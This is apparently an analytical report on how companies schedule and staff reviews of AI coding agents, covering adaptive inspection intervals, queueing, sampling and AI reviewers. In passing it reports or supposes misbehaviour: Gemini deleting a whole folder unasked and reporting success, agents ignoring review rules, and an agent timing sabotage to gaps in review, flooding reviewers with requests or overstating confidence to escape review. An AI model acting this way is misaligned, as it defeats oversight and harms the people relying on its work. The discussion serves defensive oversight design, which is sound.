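Both methods need estimates before the job starts, although Zhou and colleagues let the user recalculate the schedule after finding an error. *Cadence* instead describes a language model that monitors a coding agent and adjusts the interval between inspections according to what it finds. The first inspection comes after five steps. If the agent is making progress, even with minor slips, the monitor gives it advice and waits seven steps before the next inspection, then nine, and so on up to 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the monitor discards the agent's proposed step, has it try again, and returns to the five-step interval.

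A monitor that inspects a healthy 46-step run at steps 5, 12, 21, 32 and 45 makes five inspections, while one that inspects every five steps makes nine.

The case for adjusting the interval is based on the experiment with fixed intervals, in which frequent inspection helped mainly when work was going wrong. The work going wrong was the 155 of 300 bug-fixing tasks that the agent had failed without a monitor. The agent solved 37 of these tasks when inspected every three steps and 22 when inspected every 15.

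The agent's success rate of at least 88% on the healthy runs is a little less reassuring than it sounds, because it had solved all 145 of these tasks alone. At the worst interval, it failed 17 of them with a monitor. Chance accounts for some of these failures, since an agent doesn't always get the same result twice, and for some of the successes among the 155.

In the main test, the monitor used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the agent used Google's weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of tasks solved rose from 17.00% without a monitor to 42.33% with one. With a different agent program, the share rose from 24.00% to 39.67%. To find out how much of the improvement came from adjusting the interval, the researchers fixed the interval and left the rest of the monitor unchanged.

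| Inspection interval | Tasks solved | Inspections per task |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted during the run | 42.33% | 5.9 |
| Every 3 steps | 45.67% | 12.5 |
| Every 5 steps | 42.00% | 8.0 |
| Every 7 steps | 33.33% | 5.1 |

Most of the improvement evidently came from the monitor's advice and its ability to discard bad steps. Adjusting the interval produced about the same result as inspecting every five steps, with a quarter fewer inspections. Inspecting every three steps may have been better still, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Lengthening the interval faster seemed to hurt performance. The agent solved 37.00% of tasks when the interval grew by four steps after each good inspection instead of two, and 34.00% when it grew by six.

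The gain was also smaller with a better agent. GPT-5-mini solved 48.33% of the tasks alone and 53.00% with the monitor, an improvement of less than five points instead of 25. This may be partly because the agent finished in fewer steps, which left the monitor fewer chances to intervene.

A person couldn't replace this monitor, because few people could inspect an agent every five steps. But a company could apply the same rule in hours, for example by starting with reviews every three hours, adding an hour after each clean review, and going back to three after a serious error. The savings are likely to be modest. Suppose half of a company's agent work is like the worked example, with a best interval of three hours, and the other half has one-sixteenth the hazard rate and a best interval of 12 hours. If the company can't tell them apart, its best single interval is about four hours. Knowing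 from the start which work was which would cut its varying costs by only 14%, because a somewhat wrong interval raises those costs only slightly. An adaptive schedule saves less, since the company has to learn which work is which as it goes.

Clean reviews also tell a company only slowly how reliable its agent is. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent with a 20-hour horizon has a 90% chance of working for three hours without a spoiling error, and an agent with a five-hour horizon has a 66% chance. If the company starts out thinking it is equally likely to have either agent, one clean review raises the probability that it has the better one to only 58%, and three raise it to 72%. The company therefore has little reason to lengthen the interval between reviews by more than a small amount each time.

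Maintenance engineers have a better basis for adjusting their inspections, because wear accumulates and they can see a failure coming. In *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024), the time until the next inspection depends on the wear just measured and shortens as the most worn part nears failure. An agent, by contrast, can suddenly misread a specification after 20 hours of perfect work.

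### Early checks and actions that cannot be undone

Early reviews make sense for some jobs, but the 29% saving on early errors is weaker evidence for them than it seems. The saving from intermediate checks is measured against a single check at the end, where an early error spoils nearly all the work. If a company already reviews every three hours and its reviewers catch the errors, an error in the first interval wastes no more work than one in the last.

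Reviews should be closer together at the start if reviewers reread everything, if the agent makes more errors early on, or if the company doesn't yet know how good the agent is. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' study compared the agent to a new employee, whose work they would check at intermediate stages until they had reason to trust it. Hamilton's falling hazard rates and the failed runs in which the median error came 18% of the way through both suggest that agents make more errors early. A missed error also does more damage early in a job, because more later work depends on it.

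A company can make the first check before the agent starts work. Zhou and colleagues suggest having agents present a plan for approval, since early errors often come from poorly communicated goals. In the migration, a reviewer could read the proposed database layout in a few minutes and might find a misunderstanding that would otherwise go unnoticed until hour 10. After that, the end of a stage is often a convenient time for a review. The stage-by-stage checkpoints in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* also limit the damage any single decision by the agent can do.

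But some of the most dangerous steps come late. The migration might end with the agent moving customer records to the new database and deleting the old one. A schedule based on rework could easily have its longest gap between checkpoints there, because the agent has done many hours of good work by then. All the calculations so far also assume that someone can redo spoiled work, which is not true of deleted records. Zhou and colleagues recommend that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent is thought to be.

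Irreversible actions can also come early. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early one limits the corrections possible for the rest of the job. If the agent deletes the original test data in hour 2, every later reviewer has less to check the application against.

Human review has to come before the action, and the agent can't be relied on to request it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which an instruction changed abruptly from archiving one file to deleting everything in a folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything without asking and reported success. In another case, a five-million-dollar transfer failed only because of insufficient funds. *Agent-Native Applications* describes a design in which developers list the actions that need approval and the software enforces the list. The software can also trigger a review during the run if it detects unusual behavior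 or rising costs.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a barrier of this kind on agents that often "corrected" work that was already right when users falsely accused them of mistakes. The barrier blocked destructive actions until the agent pointed to evidence in its files or the user confirmed a second time, which reduced harmful corrections by about 72%. A written rule requiring the same evidence worked nearly as well, but an agent can ignore a rule, whereas the barrier prevents the action in software.

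A confirmation request is useful only if it describes the action accurately. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) observes that web-browsing agents commonly ask for confirmation before irreversible actions, and that this protection fails if a malicious web page has misled the agent about what a button does. The user then approves the action based on the agent's mistaken description. In the migration, the reviewer should see the actual deletion command and the name of the database it affects, rather than the agent's summary.

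A few mandatory checks add little to the review load. At 15 minutes of fixed time each, four would take an hour of reviewer time over the whole migration. The company can save some of that hour by combining the checks with regular reviews due at about the same time.

### If the agent behaves well only while checks are frequent

None of these methods accounts for an agent that changes its behavior in response to the schedule. An adaptive schedule is particularly vulnerable to such an agent because good behavior leads to less supervision. Suppose the company starts with a three-hour interval and adds an hour after each clean review, up to a maximum of 12. An agent that needed ten uninterrupted hours to do something a reviewer would stop could get them by working well for the first 42 hours.

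People respond to inspections in a similar way. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi studied US nursing homes, where inspections are officially unannounced but follow a predictable pattern. The homes slackened after an inspection and worked harder as the next one approached, and patient survival fell and rose accordingly. Nursing homes have obvious reasons to save effort between inspections. Whether an AI agent would have a comparable reason depends on its goals, which its reviewers can't observe directly.

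Unpredictable reviews are one remedy. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle analyze an employer who inspects a worker and fires them if they are caught shirking. They find that predictable inspections are best when effort mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones are best when it mainly prevents breakdowns. A company worried about sabotage is trying to prevent a breakdown, which suggests random reviews. The analogy is loose because an agent may not mind losing its job, but random reviews can still catch sabotage they don't deter.

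Scheduling reviews completely at random, so that one is equally likely at every moment, doubles the average wait between an error and the next review, from half the average interval to a full one. In the worked example, this raises the lowest possible varying cost by 41%, from about $4,000 to $5,700 over the migration. Choosing each interval at random between two and four hours adds less than 2%, but the agent can still count on at least two hours alone after each review. A company could instead keep a regular schedule and add surprise reviews, ten of which would take two and a half hours of fixed reviewer time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers a similar combination for outside reviews of AI developers, who can also prepare for an inspection if they know when it is coming.

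Starting a fresh agent for every episode helps hide the schedule, provided the files it inherits don't reveal it. A repository often records when each change was approved and by whom, so an agent could work out from the dates that reviews were becoming rarer. The company would have to keep these records where the agent can't read them.

Reviewing less often as a job goes on may still make sense. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) finds that an employer monitoring a worker over time should make checks less frequent but more precise, and dismiss the worker immediately if a check reveals bad behavior. By that standard, a company that lengthens the interval between reviews should also make each review more thorough. *Cadence* lengthens the interval without changing what the monitor does at each inspection.

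Clean reviews are mainly evidence about the hazard rate. If a company worries that the agent might be waiting for an opportunity, clean reviews shouldn't lower the price *s* it puts on unsupervised time. With *s* at $12.50, the best interval hardly depends on the agent's horizon, so such a company gains almost nothing by adapting the interval to the agent's record.

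## Staffing the checkpoints

The calculations so far give the review interval that suits one agent, and they assume that a reviewer is available whenever the agent stops. A company that reviews every 1.7 hours therefore needs someone who is free that often. A reviewer who also oversees other agents may be unable to keep to that interval.

### How many agents one reviewer can serve

Suppose a company runs *m* agents, each of which does an hour's worth of human work per hour. Each agent finishes a batch every *L* hours, so reviewers receive *m*/*L* batches an hour, and each batch takes them *a* + *bL* to review. If *r* people review full time, the share of their time that incoming work takes up is

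m(a + bL)/(rL)

This is the reviewer utilisation. When it is above 1, work arrives faster than the reviewers can handle it, so a single reviewer can serve at most *L*/(*a* + *bL*) agents. The table uses the earlier figures of 15 minutes (0.25 hours) for *a* and six minutes (0.1 hours) per hour of work for *b*.

| Interval | Time for one review | Most agents per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 21 minutes | 2.9 |
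| 3 hours | 33 minutes | 5.5 |
| 6 hours | 51 minutes | 7.1 |
| 24 hours | 2 hours 39 minutes | 9.1 |

The number stays below 10 however long the interval, because someone who spends six minutes on each hour of agent work can review at most ten hours of it in an hour. Only a lower *b*, meaning lighter or quicker reading, raises this limit.

Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on code review, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). At 12.5%, eight developers provide as much review time as one full-time reviewer. If each agent needs a review every three hours, the eight together can support five agents.

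Each batch may also need human work after the first review. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), the average change at Google takes about 60 minutes of active shepherding between going out for review and final submission. If an agent's three-hour batch needs as much shepherding from a person, it takes 93 minutes of human time instead of 33, and one person can serve only 1.9 agents.

The most generous assumption is that agents work at a person's pace. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep up with coding by luck, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

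If an agent works *v* times as fast as a person, utilisation is *v* times as high. Suppose *v* is 10, so the agent does an hour of human work in six minutes. A three-hour batch then arrives every 18 minutes and takes 33 minutes to review, so one agent needs nearly two full-time reviewers. Even with very long intervals between reviews, one reviewer can keep up with at most one agent. In the 160-hour migration, the agent takes 16 hours to do the work and the reviews take 29.5 hours. If the agent stops for each review, it spends almost two thirds of the job waiting, and a faster agent would save little time.

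An agent that works around the clock at a person's pace does 168 hours of work a week, while a reviewer works 40. With reviews every three hours, one reviewer can serve 1.3 such agents.

### What happens while work waits for review

A utilisation just below 1 is still too high, because batches arrive irregularly and some reviews run long. When two agents finish together or one review takes all afternoon, the reviewer has little spare time to catch up.

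A simple queue shows how quickly the waiting grows. Suppose there is one reviewer, batches arrive at random moments, and review times vary randomly around an average of *S* (an exponential distribution, in technical terms). If a new batch finds *N* others waiting or under review on average, it waits *W* = *NS*. *N* in turn equals the number of batches that arrive per hour multiplied by the hours each one spends waiting and under review, which is *W* + *S*. Since the arrival rate multiplied by *S* is the utilisation, ρ, this gives

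W = ρ(W + S), and therefore W = S × ρ/(1 − ρ)

| Utilisation | Average wait, in review times | Average wait if a review takes 33 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 33 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 2.2 hours |
| 90% | 9 | 5 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 10.5 hours |

When a reviewer is at 90% utilisation, the agents' work waits for most of a working day. Real waits may be shorter. If every review took the same time, the average wait would be half as long, and a company can shorten it further by staggering its agents so that they don't finish at the same time.

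A team can have its agents stop until someone has reviewed their work. The queue then cannot grow without limit, because a stopped agent sends nothing new. But if the lengths of episodes and reviews are as random as in the queue above, and each agent works an average of three hours between reviews, five agents sharing one reviewer do as much work as 3.7 agents that never wait. Ten do as much as 5.3, so the second five add less than two agents' worth of output. This may be acceptable, since a stopped agent costs almost nothing, but work takes longer to finish and managers have to accept idle agents.

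Each agent could instead keep working while its last batch waits for review. An error in that batch then spoils everything the agent builds during the wait and the review, plus half an interval's work before that. The next table shows the effect for five agents and one reviewer.

| Interval | Utilisation | Average wait | Average work built on an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 113% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
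| 3 hours | 92% | 6.1 hours | 8.1 hours |
| 4.5 hours | 78% | 2.5 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 6 hours | 71% | 2.1 hours | 5.9 hours |
| 12 hours | 60% | 2.2 hours | 9.7 hours |

In the worked example, the square-root rule gave a review interval of three hours, assuming that an error would spoil an hour and a half of work on average. When the reviewer is busy and the agents keep working while they wait, an error spoils more than eight hours of work on average, and reviewing every six hours would be safer. The agents also start each new stretch from unreviewed work, which breaks one of the conditions a boundary must meet to limit an agent's horizon. If the agents were ten times as fast, a six-hour wait would produce 60 hours' worth of unreviewed work.

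Larger batches are therefore a sensible response to a shortage of reviewers, up to a point. Teams also end up with them without deciding to, because an agent that keeps working while it waits for review has usually finished more by the time the reviewer gets to it. The reviewer then reads one large batch instead of two small ones, and the interval between reviews is longer than the company chose.

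Adding a reviewer works much better. With two people sharing one queue, five agents and a three-hour interval, utilisation falls to 46% and the average wait falls from six hours to about nine minutes. Each reviewer is free for more than half the day and can spend that time on other work that can be interrupted, though the spare capacity looks wasteful in a budget.

The two reviewers can share a queue only if both understand all the work. Woodruff (2026), who writes a software newsletter, reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews in data from several hundred software firms. He concludes that a company can't fix a shortage of review capacity simply by hiring, because that capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system. For the migration, it would make sense to have a second person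 read along from the first week, before they are needed.

### What happened at firms that adopted coding agents

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said that each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests than before AI coding tools. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so records of actual work are better evidence.

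The data on several hundred firms come from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), which uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks engineering teams' work. The August version covers 718 firms up to March 2026. The November version, as Woodruff summarises it, covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, up to August 2026.

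Chen and Stratton estimate the effect of AI agents by using the fact that firms adopted them at different times. They compare how work changed at firms that adopted agents with how it changed over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all the firms equally. The comparison is fair only if, without agents, work at the adopting firms would have changed as it did at the others. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because the time a firm takes to buy such tools depends on factors such as legal approval and pilot projects, which have little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

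Several of the August review figures in the next table come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of a paper. The paper's abstract confirms that review times and comments rose.

| Change after a firm adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
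| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished issues | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |

An issue is an item of work in the firm's planning software, and it counts as finished once its code is in use. Firms wrote far more code but finished only slightly more issues. Chen and Stratton predicted how long each issue would take an engineer and found no sign that issues had simply become bigger. Older AI assistants, which only suggest code as a person types, had raised the number of pull requests by a statistically insignificant 5%.

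The estimate for finished work isn't stable. The August version ruled out an increase of more than 12%, but three months later the central estimate was above 12%. The newer data cover five more months, when agents were better, and a different set of firms. Either difference could explain the change.

Firms seem to have drawn their extra reviewers from existing staff. The August version finds no significant change in employment. According to Woodruff, the November version estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

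### Whether volume or quality causes the delay

If review takes longer because agents write more code, adding reviewers will solve the problem. If it takes longer because the code is worse, *b* has risen, and each reviewer can serve fewer agents.

A larger volume of equally good code would make changes wait longer for a reviewer, but it should not make the reviews themselves take longer. In the November data, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer once they had begun. Pipeline Mag, citing the August version, reports that the share of pull requests sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%, while the size of pull requests didn't change significantly. It concludes that agents deliver worse drafts and that adding reviewers treats the wrong problem. Woodruff reports that the study attributes the delays to both volume and quality.

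Reviewers may also have become stricter. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed. AI-generated changes had caused outages at the engineer's company, which now required a senior engineer to approve AI-generated code. Only one person on the project was allowed to do so, and that person looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week, so better code would have done little to shorten the wait.

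*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) offers some evidence that agents write code no worse than people do. In popular repositories, changes by agents showed signs of security weaknesses no more often than changes by people, and needed no more follow-up work per line after they were merged. But people had reviewed much of this code before it was merged, so these results may be weak evidence about the quality of the agents' drafts. Agents differed more from one another than from people. Compared with the same baseline, the odds that someone would later undo a change were half as high for the best agent and 31% higher for the worst. A company that switches agents should therefore measure *b* again.

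The labour estimates suggest that most of the extra work for reviewers comes from volume. If review labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, each pull request took only about 6% more labour. That is close to what the rise in change requests would predict. If a three-hour batch that comes back needs another 15 minutes of fixed time and half the original reading time, raising the share of returned batches from 13% to 25% adds 8% to reviewer time. It adds much more to the elapsed time, because a review stays open while the author makes the changes. So worse drafts may explain why reviews take longer to finish, while adding little to the number of reviewers firms need. This depends on how well Chen and Stratton can estimate labour from records of activity, which is hard to do.

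Observational data can't settle the matter, because firms choose when to adopt agents. A firm that introduces them may reorganise its teams or tighten its rules in the same month. Jellyfish's customers pay to have their engineering measured, and Woodruff suspects that they are more disciplined than most firms. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after adoption, which is consistent with reviewers catching the additional mistakes. However, bug reports are a poor measure of serious outages.

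Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, shows how easily such data can mislead. Awan followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, along with 228 developers in repositories where no agents were active. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes what might look like overload to wider changes in the industry. Reviews at Chen and Stratton's firms became slower over a similar period. Reviewers evidently do not all respond to more work in the same way.

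A second large study supports the broader finding that people limit how much agents get done. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Roughly, if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI effort, firms would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only 2.5%. According to Pipeline Mag's summary, autonomous agents increased saved code changes by 240% but releases by only 30%.

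Chen and Stratton also simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. The plateau in the first case has the same cause as the limit of ten agents per reviewer.

### Reviewers who get tired

The queue above assumes that a heavy load delays reviews without making them worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets worse after too many reviews. Software scores the risk of each action an agent proposes, lets low-scoring actions through, and sends the rest to a person for approval. The reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first *C* reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. If *C* is 25, the chance is down to 20% by the 65th review.

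Dangerous actions can get through if the software sends too few actions for review and lets some through itself, or if it sends so many that a tired reviewer approves them. Protection therefore rises and then falls as the software sends more. Turan ran the model on 125 actions, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking.

| Reviews before tiring (*C*) | Best share to send for review | Danger that gets through at the best share | Danger that gets through if everything is sent |
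|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even the best policies let a great deal through, partly because Turan deliberately chose difficult actions that the software scored badly. Reviewing everything was worse than reviewing about two thirds, at every level of reviewer stamina.

An attacker could get a harmful action approved by hiding it among many harmless ones. When the software sends 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the harmful one a 40% chance of approval. When it sends 26%, the reviewer still catches the harmful action after about 100 harmless ones, but not after 250. An agent could do the same to its reviewer by constantly asking for approval.

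The rise and fall follows directly from how Turan assumes people tire, as the paper acknowledges. Turan didn't fit the curve to real reviewers, and recommends a study that would. The model also leaves out breaks, and it counts requests. A reviewer who spends 33 minutes reading each three-hour batch gets through only about 13 a day at 90% utilisation, so hours of concentration may matter more for them than the number of decisions. The model is a much better fit for a developer who has to approve hundreds of single commands.

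The evidence from people is indirect. Newman and colleagues reported draining, hurried reviews in their survey, and He and colleagues found silent approvals. Both findings fit the model, but neither study measured how many errors a person catches early and late in the day. Chen and Stratton's reviewers wrote more comments under pressure, so a heavy load doesn't always produce careless approval.

If Turan is even roughly right, a company that can't add reviewers may be safer with fewer reviews. For single actions, it could require human approval only for irreversible ones and let the software allow the rest.

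### Signs that reviewers are overloaded

A very high approval rate is the easiest sign to spot, but a good agent also produces one. The company can work out what rate to expect from the agent's horizon. An agent with a 20-hour horizon makes a spoiling error in about one three-hour batch in ten. If reviewers approve 99% of such batches, that rate is justified only if the agent's horizon is more than 200 hours. For comparison, reviewers at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study asked for changes to 13% of pull requests before the firms adopted agents.

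Shrinking review times are another warning. If a three-hour batch should take 33 minutes to review and the median falls to 15, reviewers have time to open the work and record a decision, but not to read it. The company has to compare batches of the same size, and should check whether reviews of human work have become shorter too, as Awan's results suggest they may have. Woodruff points out that a manager who looks only at time to approval can't tell real improvements, such as smaller changes and better tests, from reviewers who have stopped reading, because both shorten that time.

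The age of the oldest unreviewed batch shows whether utilisation has passed 100%. With six agents, one reviewer and a three-hour interval, utilisation is 110%. The backlog then grows by 48 minutes of reviewing every eight-hour day, which is easy to miss in the first week but adds up to two full days of reviewing after 20 working days. The average time to complete a review shows the problem late because it excludes batches still in the queue. The company should also count the batches that went ahead without review, because skipping reviews can make an overloaded queue look healthy.

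Planted errors are the best test because they measure whether reviewers catch errors, which is what the company wants from them. They have to be errors that any competent reviewer would reject. When Turan had three AI models play reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the pragmatic one judged 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one only 45, so missing a borderline case proves little. The company also needs to plant enough errors to distinguish poor reviewing from bad luck. With 20 planted errors, a reviewer who normally catches 90% will miss four or more about 13% of the time by chance, but five or more only 4% of the time.

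If the company records how many reviews each person had done that day before each planted error, and whether they caught it, it can also measure the curve that Turan had to assume. It would then know how many reviews a person should do before going home or at least switching to other work.

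## Cutting review load without lengthening episodes

A company that cannot staff a review every three hours could keep episodes short and require less human review at handoffs. It could also lengthen the episodes, but each agent would then work longer before anyone checked its work. Reviewing all 54 handoffs in the 160-hour migration takes 29.5 hours, made up of 13.5 hours of fixed time and 16 hours of reading and testing. Skipping a review saves both kinds of time, while a lighter review saves only some of the reading and testing.

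### Reviewing a random sample of handoffs

If software picked one handoff in ten at random for a full review and let the rest through, reviewer time would fall to about three hours, and one reviewer could serve about 55 agents instead of five or six.

If people review a share *p* of handoffs, and the agent repeats the same fault in *k* batches, the chance that they review at least one faulty batch is

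1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Share reviewed | Fault occurs once | 3 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |
| 25% | 25% | 58% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Sampling therefore works for faults that an agent repeats. If an agent fails to validate what users type into each settings page, a reviewer will probably find out, although someone must then repair the earlier pages. But if an agent copies the customer records to an outside server only once, that action has a 90% chance of escaping review. The figures in the table are also based on reviewers noticing the fault every time they review work that contains it. If they notice it 70% of the time, the 65% chance of catching it falls to 52%.

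An act that is rare at any one company can recur across companies that run the same model. If the model does something harmful once in each of 20 customers' migrations, reviewing a tenth of the handoffs has an 88% chance of catching it at least once. This helps a supplier that collects reports from all 20 customers, but the discovery comes too late for most of them.

Sampling also lengthens the time between checkpoints, even though each episode still lasts three hours. If people review one batch in ten, the agents work an average of 30 hours between reviews and pass each other code and notes that nobody has read. A company that reviews often for safety, and not just to save rework, shouldn't count an unreviewed handoff as a checkpoint. It should at least have the software choose the sample after each episode ends, so the agent can't know which batch a person will open.

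### Sorting work by the harm an error could do

The case for random sampling is arithmetic, but Meta has tried choosing what to review by risk on a very large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can approve and merge a code change with no human review. Most AI-written changes have to pass three checks. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial controls. A statistical model then scores how likely the change is to cause an incident in a running product. Finally, a language model must classify everything in the change as a safe kind, such as removing unused code, with at least 80% confidence.

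RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. Engineers undid the reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the reviewed changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. RADAR picks the changes least likely to fail, so these rates don't show that human review was unnecessary. They also include about 200,000 changes that RADAR didn't merge. A better test would send a random half of the approved changes to people anyway and compare the outcomes of the two halves.

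Choosing what to review by risk can find far more problems than random sampling for the same effort. To illustrate how Meta tunes its risk score, Adams and colleagues describe flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. A random 10% would include only 10% of them on average.

A company without Meta's data can use simpler rules to decide what needs human review. Osmani suggests asking what happens if the code breaks, how long it will be in use, and how many people need to understand it. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, divides agents' actions into three tiers. Agents take low-risk, reversible actions alone, notify someone of medium-risk ones, and wait for approval of anything high-risk or irreversible. The guidance includes no data on results. Kerner quotes the head of CodeRabbit,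 which sells AI code review, as saying that changes to payments, access rights and database layouts go to an engineer who owns that area.

The company should write such rules down before the work starts. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. The rules should also depend on the files and commands involved, since an agent could describe a risky change as routine.

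Sorting fails when harm comes from work that looks harmless. RADAR's language model classifies added tests as safe, which could include the weak test from hour 2 of the earlier example. Meta partly guards against this by excluding recurring AI jobs with "test" in their names. In the migration, a person should read the tests even if they skip the settings pages.

### Asking the agent how sure it is

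An agent's stated confidence is another way to choose what people review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence percentage, and any answer with confidence below a chosen threshold went to a person. No clinicians took part, and the researchers assumed that they would be right 90% of the time.

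Each agent's threshold was set on half the questions and tested on the other half. To pass, the agent and its reviewers together had to be at least 76% reliable, with a statistical margin for luck. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its answers to reviewers, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5.

Sonnet 5 needed less help because its confidence predicted its mistakes better. Given one right answer and one wrong one, it was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for guessing.

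The researchers aimed for 81% when they set the thresholds, to leave room for error. If answers were sent for review at random, reviewers who are right 90% of the time would need to check just under half of them to reach 81%. Compared with that, selecting answers by confidence reduced the share of answers reviewed by roughly 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and about nine for GPT-5.4.

These savings apply to a modest reliability target. At an 85% target, every agent had to send more than 90% of its answers to human reviewers. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, because 85% plus the five-point margin equals the reviewers' 90% accuracy. Some agents also gave confidence figures too coarse to be useful. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values and passed only by sending every answer to reviewers.

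An agent's confidence is harder to interpret in a chain. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) warns that tidy outputs can hide the uncertainty behind them. In the migration, one agent might guess that a column holds prices in cents and write "prices are in cents" in its note. The next agent would then build on the guess as if it were fact. A handoff note should therefore record what the agent was unsure of and how to check it.

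A company can set the threshold to match its reviewers' capacity. *LEASH* (2026) does something similar with agents that operate a computer. It uses scores from past tasks to choose a threshold that sends a target share of tasks to a stronger AI model. The actual share only approximately matches the target, so a company that sends tasks to people instead would need some spare reviewer capacity.

Escalating work to human reviewers only when an agent is uncertain misses confident mistakes. It also misses deliberate misbehavior, since an agent can report high confidence to avoid review. An agent's reported confidence is therefore a good basis for adding reviews but a poor one for skipping them on risky work.

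### Tests and AI reviewers

Tests and AI reviewers can check every batch before a person opens it. In the November 2026 study by Newman and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, 78% of respondents who answered the question said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. But people who used AI review more, or saw more of its comments, did not have less difficulty keeping up with the volume. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty.

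Overload probably leads people to use AI, rather than AI use causing the overload. One developer in the 24 interviews wrote a review agent because reviews could otherwise have filled eight hours a day. We also can't tell from the survey how these developers would have coped without AI.

But the saving is likely to be small if people still read everything that passes, because the software only spares them the batches in which it catches an error. With a five-hour horizon, about a third of three-hour batches contain a spoiling error. If software catches 60% of those and sends them back, people open a fifth fewer batches. With a 20-hour horizon, one batch in ten contains an error, and people open 6% fewer. To save much more, people have to read less of what the software approves.

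That would be risky with the tools these developers had. In the same survey, 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% said they worried just as often that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that language models reject correct code and accept faulty code, and that more detailed instructions can make them more likely to report errors that don't exist. Someone has to overrule each false alarm, or an agent will change code that already works.

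Software should start these checks, because agents may skip them. The research agents described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* ignored explicit rules about how often to get a review from an AI tool.

### Why an AI reviewer may miss the same errors

Two reviewers who each catch half the errors in a batch will together catch 75% if their misses are unrelated, but only 50% if they miss exactly the same errors. A model that misread a specification when it wrote the code may well misread it again when it reviews the code.

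Many companies run this risk. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, has an interest in selling companies a separate reviewer. Human review offers some protection, since 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. However, 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail.

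In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested how often two reviewers miss the same errors by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Both reviewers in the mixed pair caught 41% of the errors that the pair found, compared with 52% for the two Opus reviews.

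Using a different model seems to help, but two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A cheap model from another company did no better than the original one, and even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors. Song also discloses that one set of same-model records had to be left out because it might not have been genuine model output, and that the rest could not be verified.

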